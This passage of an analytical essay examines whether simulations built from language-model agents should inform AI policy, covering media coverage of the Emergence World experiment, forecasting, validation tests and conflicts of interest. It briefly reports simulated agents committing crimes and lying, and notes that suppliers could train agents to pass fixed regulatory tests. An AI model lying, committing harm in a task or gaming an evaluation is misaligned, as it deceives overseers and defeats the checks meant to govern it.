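Koh concedes that Aaru could not predict what Donald Trump or Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, would do, despite decades of their public statements. This seriously limits simulations of AI policy, because a few heads of government and company executives make many of the important choices.

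### Little sign of use in AI policy

Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had made simulations with language-model agents part of their work. As of December 2026, there is still no clear public case of a government changing a rule about AI because of such a simulation. The simulations of AI policy described earlier, such as the insurance market and PolicyCast, are research projects.

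Officials may be using such tools without saying so. A ministry can buy a simulated panel as easily as a drinks company can, and New Zealand's measles modelling became easy to trace only because the government released its papers. Judging by the public record, though, simulated societies have affected the debate about AI mainly through news coverage, and Emergence World received a lot of it.

### How Emergence World became a league table

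Akkil and colleagues had declined to use their five towns to rank the models that played the residents, but on 28 May 2026 *Fortune* ran the headline "Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest", which went on to say that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct. The article itself (Angelo, 2026) is more careful. It gives the length of the runs, the number of agents and the exact version of each model, so readers who go past the headline can learn that the comparison was between ten copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten of Grok 4.1 Fast.

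Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reported most of the same conditions and raised two useful doubts. Its writer noticed that the experiment did not seem to define a crime, and that Emergence used the results to recommend a kind of safeguard it sells. But the line under the headline, "If Elon Musk's bot ruled the world, total societal collapse would apparently follow," turns a result about ten agents in one artificial town into a forecast about the world, even if as a joke.

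The ranking also depends on the measure used. The Gemini town had 683 crimes in 15 days, nearly four times the Grok town's total of 183, but the Grok town's crimes took place in about four days, so both towns had roughly 46 a day. Measured by survival, Gemini did as well as Claude.

Both articles quote the company's blog post, so their writers may never have seen the paper's caveats. None of the coverage compared here mentioned the prompt that told agents they could gain influence through physical dominance, which was the most consequential omission. Readers who don't know about the prompt will think the models came up with the crimes on their own.

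| Detail of the experiment | Angelo | Gizmodo | Incident monitor's entry on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents in each town | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact model versions | Yes | Yes | No |
| 683 crimes in the Gemini town | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts that encouraged conflict | No | No | No |
| 18 confirmed lies in the Claude town | No | No | No |
| Variation between repeated runs | No | No | No |

The last column refers to a database of AI incidents hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. Software writes the summaries from news coverage, and the site publishes them with a disclaimer that they do not represent the OECD's official views. According to the summary *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, Claude and Gemini both "maintained order", but the Gemini town had more crimes than the other four towns combined. The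 software probably counted the survival of all ten agents as order.

The database also classifies the experiment as an AI incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than as a hazard. It lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)" and the industry as real estate. An earlier entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, covers the same experiment and lists Gemini's agents among those responsible for arson, theft and violence. Anyone counting incidents in this database to argue for or against regulation could therefore count one experiment twice and include a death that happened only in software. No regulator is known to have relied on either entry.

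Readers can overlook the uncertainty around a forecast date even when the forecast uses no simulated agents, as happened with the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a written forecasting exercise, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of having happened, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5 per cent chance, 2027 15 per cent, and the next three years 14, 12 and 10. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that the event will come later, and the median falls in 2030. Many readers took the title as a flat prediction. When Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that he now expected something like 2030,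 news reports presented it as a delay. This was partly true, since his estimate had moved, but it had never been simply 2027. The authors later added a note to their website explaining this. They bear more of the blame than the builders of World3 do for the oil dates, because they put the year in the title. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but he did not name any policy that it had changed.

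## Arguments over when a simulation may inform AI governance

The case for governments using simulated societies to help write AI rules is weaker than it seems, though its three premises are largely true. Supporters argue that AI policy can't wait for experience, that governments can rarely run real experiments on it, and that officials always rely on some model of the world, so an explicit model is better than a hidden one.

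### Waiting for experience

The computing that developers use to train the most advanced AI models has doubled roughly every five to ten months, according to research that Le and colleagues cite. If a law takes two years to go from first draft to taking effect, the largest training runs would grow between 5-fold and 28-fold in that time at that rate. A threshold meant for a few exceptional systems may therefore cover ordinary products by the time the law applies.

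*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a policy paper by an engineering academic in Argentina, gives another reason not to wait. Companies adapt to rules, and some of the changes they make are hard to undo once they have invested in them. If the rules are stricter for "high-risk" systems, a company can split its product into parts that each count as low-risk, or pass the risky step to its customers. Compliance then rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz wants regulators to treat a policy as a hypothesis and simulate it before adopting it, mainly to find unintended consequences rather than to predict numbers.

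The speed of AI development is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it isn't enough to justify a simulation. A legislature can also pass a provisional rule, watch what happens and revise it, which Paz recommends as well. Simulating first helps most when an early mistake would be hard to reverse, or when regulators don't know what to watch for. Rapid change also counts against simulations, because one that imitates last year's companies and AI systems goes out of date as fast as the law does.

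A simulation also cannot reveal evasion that its designer has ruled out. In the insurance market described earlier, insured firms could not become careless because the researchers had fixed the accidents in advance. A regulator looking for loopholes needs simulated companies that can restructure, relocate and mislead.

### Doing without experiments

A regulator can't test AI licensing by releasing a dangerous system in half the country and requiring licenses in the other half. The university emergency planners who worked with Li and colleagues had a similar problem, because they couldn't stage a real bomb threat at a graduation. The researchers chose emergency planning partly because experiments in that field are impossible and records of past emergencies are scarce.

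The same scarcity makes it hard to check a simulation. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) points out that weather models became trusted because forecasters could compare millions of forecasts with the actual weather. A first-of-its-kind rule for advanced AI has no such record, so a simulation would be most valuable where it is hardest to check.

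*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of simulated people. Researchers can use them to explore, for instance to choose which of twenty warning labels to test on real people. They can also use them to confirm a finding without asking real people. A rough resemblance to human answers may be enough for exploration, because a later study will catch the mistakes. It isn't enough for confirmation, even if the average error is zero.

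Suppose 55 per cent of one party's voters and 45 per cent of the other's support an AI licensing law. If a simulation puts support at 60 and 40 per cent, the overall average of 50 is correct, but the gap between the parties is twice its true size. Hullman and colleagues therefore require that the model's errors don't vary with whatever the researcher is comparing. They admit that anyone who could be confident of this would not need the simulation.

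They prefer to combine a large simulated sample with a small human one. Suppose the drone council simulates 5,000 residents, and 70 per cent support a noise fee. It then asks 200 real residents, and 55 per cent support the fee, compared with 68 per cent of their simulated copies. The copies overstated support by 13 points, so the council subtracts 13 from 70 and estimates that 57 per cent of residents support the fee.

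The correction removes the bias if the 200 are a random sample, but the gain in precision depends on how often the copies match their originals. If they disagree 15 per cent of the time, the combined estimate is about as precise as a survey of 350 people. If they disagree 25 per cent of the time, it is about as precise as a survey of 205, so the 5,000 simulated residents add almost no precision.

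This is probably the soundest way to use simulated people in a policy study, but it requires real people who can answer the question. It would work for studying public reactions to a label on AI-written news, but not for predicting how a handful of leading AI companies will respond to licensing, since there aren't 200 such companies to sample.

### An explicit model instead of a hidden one

Forrester's argument that everyone already uses a mental model is hard to dispute. He also thought a precise model could be useful before it was accurate. In a passage quoted in Richardson's *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, he wrote that precise assumptions show "the kinds of things which can happen", and that modellers can improve the numbers later if those things prove important.

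But besides relying on a private hunch or a simulation, officials can ask ten experts, whose disagreement will at least show how uncertain the answer is. And the benefit that Forrester described comes from making assumptions precise enough for a critic to attack, not from precise results, which can make a guess look like a measurement.

Language-model agents often supply the second kind of precision without the first, because nobody can read the assumptions in a model's weights. Asking a simulated resident to explain its answers doesn't help much. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning left out features of the prompt that had changed their answers.

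A critic can still challenge such a simulation by changing the prompt or model and rerunning it, but that takes access and money. Designers can reduce the problem by putting more of the simulation into explicit rules and formulas, as Li and Tao recommend.

### Choosing policies with adjustable weights

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) shows how far that approach can go. The study started from short stories, written by GPT-4, about harms that AI might cause in the American media in about five years. Separate groups of stories covered political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public had proposed countermeasures, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI.

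For a given set of measures, a language model rewrote each story as if the measures were in force. Another model, tuned to match ratings by members of the public, scored how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The program then gave the set a total score:

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

Here *M* is the fall in perceived harm, *C* is the cost and *D* is how strongly the public wanted the measures. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best-scoring sets, mixes them, makes small random changes and repeats.

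| What the weights favour | Measures chosen, on average | Fall in severity on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and low cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction and public support | 7 | 1.73 |
| Mostly public support | 2 | 1.19 |
| Mostly low cost | 2 | 1.42 |

The choice of weights therefore determines whether the simulation recommends one measure or eleven. This is a useful feature, because a legislator who cares more about cost can change β and see how the recommendation changes. When the researchers left cost out, two thirds of the runs included at least one measure that their experts had judged unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

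Other value judgments are less visible. The researchers weighted severity almost twice as heavily as the number of people affected, and they estimated the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement. The scores also describe how harmful a rewritten story seems, not how much harm a measure prevents.

In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, one measure achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement that eleven did. For political manipulation, that measure was that technology companies should be transparent about data collection and use. Transparency may be that powerful, but it seems more likely that a language model, once told that a policy exists, tends to write a story in which the policy works. Barnett and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that such simulations should "support, never replace, decision-makers".

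### False precision, politics and public debate

Critics of policy modelling often object first to numbers that look more certain than they are. In 2020, modellers told the British government to expect 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 if it did nothing. When they varied only one uncertain quantity, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000, as Saltelli and colleagues note. Language-model simulations encourage the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues reported adoption in their simulated insurance market to a hundredth of a percentage point, from only three starting points.

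Statistical error bars don't solve this if the underlying answers are wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model labelled data with 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary statistical analysis of those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30 per cent, and intervals that should have contained the truth 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

The usual reply is that modellers should publish ranges of results. Saltelli and colleagues want them to vary every uncertain part of a model at once, including its equations. When some of these researchers did this for forecasts of the world's irrigated farmland, the results varied more than fivefold. The method would suit simulated societies too, but the range would cover only the prompts and models that somebody thought to try.

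Making the simulation bigger may not help. The US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain with 286 linked models, but a crucial quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. A simulation of ten million citizens would have the same weakness if its result depended on whether three AI companies obey a rule. The news service of Saltelli's university, UOC (2020), reported that he had expected more criticism from modellers, many of whom are committed to building ever larger models. They have a reasonable defence, since leaving out a single detail can ruin a model. The evacuation simulation put the crowding in the wrong place until it included the graduates' families.

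A model can also make a political choice look like a technical result. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of the "value of a statistical life", the amount a government will spend to prevent one death. An analyst needs such a number to compare safety measures, but choosing it is a moral and political decision. Barnett and colleagues show that modellers can make some of these choices explicit, which ordinary political argument often fails to do. However, their weights don't show who chose the harms or wrote the stories.

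Luo and colleagues fear that simulations will displace political argument because most legislators can't examine a simulation's assumptions. Authority would then pass to those who built the simulation and those who paid for it, and legislators would defer to the result instead of using it to inform their own judgment.

The replies come mainly from practice. The emergency planners challenged their simulation's results from the first version, and Barnett and colleagues suggest starting a debate from the variety of policies their program finds. Debate without simulations isn't always open either, since officials rely on experts and forecasts that few voters see. But the planners knew more about the stadium than the program included, and they could ignore it. China's one-child policy is a warning, because most of the people affected could neither check the projection nor refuse the rule. The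 danger seems greatest when officials use a simulation late, to choose between options they have already picked. It seems smaller when the public sees several runs with different assumptions early, while people can still add options.

### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs an important decision. The first is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical output. Such a simulation should play no significant role unless its builders have checked it against what the communities themselves report, gathered its data with their participation, and disclosed which differences within the group it can't capture. If that isn't possible, the builders should leave the group out and say so prominently. The concern is that a provisional result becomes the baseline for later models once it is in an official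 record.

The second precondition is participation. The people a simulation represents should help choose its scenarios, measures of success and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds it. They should also help validate it, see the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. Asking them only to comment on finished results does not meet this precondition.

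Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any divergence between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about their own future behaviour, as were the heirs who said in a survey that they would keep their parents' wealth managers. A divergence should start an investigation, with the burden of proof on the modeller.

The third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned the simulation should not control its validation, and affected people should have a defined way to challenge the result. In the United States, people who challenge a discriminatory policy usually need to trace it to a decision by an identifiable body. If an agency says that a simulation produced the policy, and there is no record of how it did so, those people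 may have no decision to challenge.

To make this practical, Luo and colleagues want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports", and to update them as new users adopt the simulation. A report would cover:

- who built the simulation, how, and whom they consulted
- how they validated it, and why that was enough for the population in question
- who should interpret the results, and how
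- where people have used it, and what went well or badly

Such a report could have helped in New Zealand, where a figure for one district became a warning about the whole country, but only if it had accompanied the figure whenever people quoted it. The most important limits therefore belong in the same sentence as the result.

The preconditions work best when users are willing to follow them. A government that wants to use a simulation against immigrants won't invite them to help design it, and a ministry that quietly buys a simulated panel won't publish a report. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these tools slowly, which leaves time to establish norms, and they think voluntary rules can work because the field is small. They also appeal to developers' interests, noting that public support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover from the Three Mile Island accident.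 These are reasons to start with voluntary norms, but a right to challenge a decision requires a law.

Participation is also harder to define for AI rules than for a housing programme. A rule on advanced AI could affect nearly everyone, but the few companies it binds will be the most eager to take part. An agency that opened the process to anyone would hear mostly from those companies.

### Tests from the system dynamics tradition

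Openness and participation don't make a simulation accurate. System dynamics modellers have worked on accuracy for decades, and they prefer to talk about building confidence in a model rather than proving it valid. In 1980 Forrester and his colleague Peter Senge published 17 tests of a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. Sterman (1983) wrote in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* that no single test could be enough.

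In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Zagonel and Corbet later combined that list with one of Sterman's and sorted the resulting 24 tests by purpose, from mapping a system to forecasting. A senior figure in the field had told them the original list was so daunting that many modellers might use none of it. Most of the tests carry over to simulated societies. The last column below applies six of them to the drone town.

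| Test | Question | In the drone town |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter assessment | Does every number stand for something real? | Possible for the size of the fee, impossible for the model's weights |
| Extreme conditions | Does the model react sensibly to extreme policies? | Charge $1 million a flight and see whether flights stop |
| Behaviour anomaly | Do odd results appear when the modeller removes an assumption? | Make the drones silent and see whether residents still complain of noise |
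| Boundary adequacy | Does the advice change when the modeller adds something left out? | Let the company move its depot out of town |
| Family member | Can the model reproduce other cases of the same kind? | Enter the details of another town that already has a fee |
| Changed-behaviour prediction | Can it predict how behaviour shifts under a new policy? | Predict the effect of a fee before a town introduces it |

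The silent-drone test would be especially useful for language models. Simulated residents who complain about the noise of silent drones are repeating what people usually say about drones rather than responding to their surroundings. World3 would have failed the boundary test in 1972, because adding steady technological improvement removed the collapse.

Forrester's group objected to using statistical tests to validate models, but in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, Sommer (1981) argued for keeping them as one stage among several. Sommer's position suits simulated societies. Researchers who check language models against people mostly compare answers, as the survey by Hullman and colleagues shows, and that reveals little about whether the model would respond correctly to a new policy. The structural tests above address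 that more directly, but a simulation could pass all but the last and still get the size of every effect wrong.

Richardson defends models built on little data, as long as their builders use them to explore. His example is Forrester's model of a city, which deliberately left out the suburbs. The simulated city decayed anyway, which suggested that suburbs weren't essential to urban decline. If it had not decayed, Forrester would have had to conclude that they were. This is a sensible use of a rough model, because either result would have been informative. Richardson also wants modellers to present several competing explanations and to trace each result to the part of the model that caused it. With language-model agents, modellers often can't trace a result any further than the model's weights.

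Forrester and Senge's tests mainly concern the model. Saltelli and colleagues also discuss the people who use it, and they want builders to recheck a model whenever somebody applies it to a new question, because its purpose changes as people pass it on. A model may pass the tests for exploration, and a minister may then quote its result as a forecast. Saltelli and colleagues also want builders to admit what they don't know, and experts to be able to say that a question has no numerical answer, as the epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once told a politician.

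### When the regulated companies supply the agents

In AI governance, the companies that a rule would bind also make the models that simulate its effects, a conflict of interest that the builders of World3 didn't have. Barnett and colleagues compared measures for limiting AI harms using OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that those models have biases and that other suppliers' models need testing. PolicyCast used Anthropic's Claude to extract the labels showing whether policies helped or harmed organisations such as leading AI labs, which include Anthropic.

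There is no evidence that either company influenced the results. In Barnett and colleagues' study, the program most often chose a duty on technology companies as the measure against political manipulation. But a supplier can cause a bias without intending to, because it decides what a model reads and how it should discuss contested subjects, including AI regulation, in which the supplier has a stake. Switching to a model that anyone can download removes the supplier's control over access but not the conflict of interest, because AI companies make most of those models too. The insurance study used one from Alibaba.

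A regulator can check for this kind of bias by running the same simulation on models from several competing suppliers, and by swapping the company names in the prompts, to see whether the results change. But rival suppliers may share an interest in light regulation, so agreement among their models doesn't prove neutrality. Luo and colleagues' rule that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation should also cover the company that supplies the agents.

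Models may also favour particular AI rules for reasons unrelated to their makers' interests. Their training text contains years of argument about AI regulation, and a simulated senator may repeat the most common position in that text instead of the senator's own. Hullman and colleagues report that models are less consistent when they play people whose opinions don't fit their profile, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration. A technology executive who wants strict licensing is a similar case, and one such executive could change the outcome of a real negotiation. Before simulating a debate on AI rules, researchers should ask the model the same questions without any persona and report its answers alongside the simulation's results.

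Simulations can also be hard to repeat. Suppliers retire models, so a company that challenges a rule in court two years later may be unable to rerun the simulation behind it. Saved prompts and answers let a court see what happened, but not what would have happened under a different assumption. An agency could insist on a model whose weights it can store, as the insurance researchers did, or require the supplier to keep the old version available. The first option may reduce accuracy, because researchers have found that the largest proprietary models imitate people best. The makers of those models also don't release their training data, which makes it harder to rule out that the data already contained the answers.

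Even a repeatable result may no longer hold when a supplier replaces the model, which is a reason to rerun the same scenarios with every major release rather than commission one large study. This needn't be prohibitively expensive. Barnett and colleagues paid $60 to $180 for each run of their program, so the 42 runs behind their table would have cost between about $2,500 and $7,600. But suppliers can train their agents to pass a fixed test, much as Paz expects companies to satisfy the wording of a rule without reducing the harm, so the regulator would need to keep some scenarios secret.

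### What would justify each use

The evidence required depends on what the regulator wants to do with the result. A persuasive illustration requires the least evidence, but it needs rules about selection, because anyone can rerun a simulation until it gives the result they want. If one simulated town in ten collapses by chance, a campaigner who runs twenty towns has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one collapse to show legislators.

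| Purpose | Example | What would warrant it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How many firms will apply for an AI licence in the first year | Predictions about similar rules, stored before the outcomes, that repeatedly beat a simple guess, with a stated range | A match with past events that the builders or the model already knew |
| Comparing policies | Licensing against compulsory insurance | A ranking that survives changes of prompt, supplier and main assumptions, evidence from a place or trial that tried one option, and a say for affected people in what counts as better | A ranking from one model and one set of weights |
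| Finding overlooked consequences | How firms might avoid an audit rule | Varied runs, agents free to evade the rule, and experts who check each idea against law and business practice | A set of runs in which nothing went wrong |
| Studying AI agents themselves | Whether purchasing agents fix prices | The models, instructions and tools that companies actually deploy, many repeated runs, tests that the supplier doesn't control, and a new test after each major release | One run per model, or results from a retired version |
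| Persuasion | Showing legislators how a delay can defeat a limit | A clear label, published prompts and assumptions, all the runs, and a result that doesn't depend on one unusual setting | A vivid transcript or a single dramatic run |
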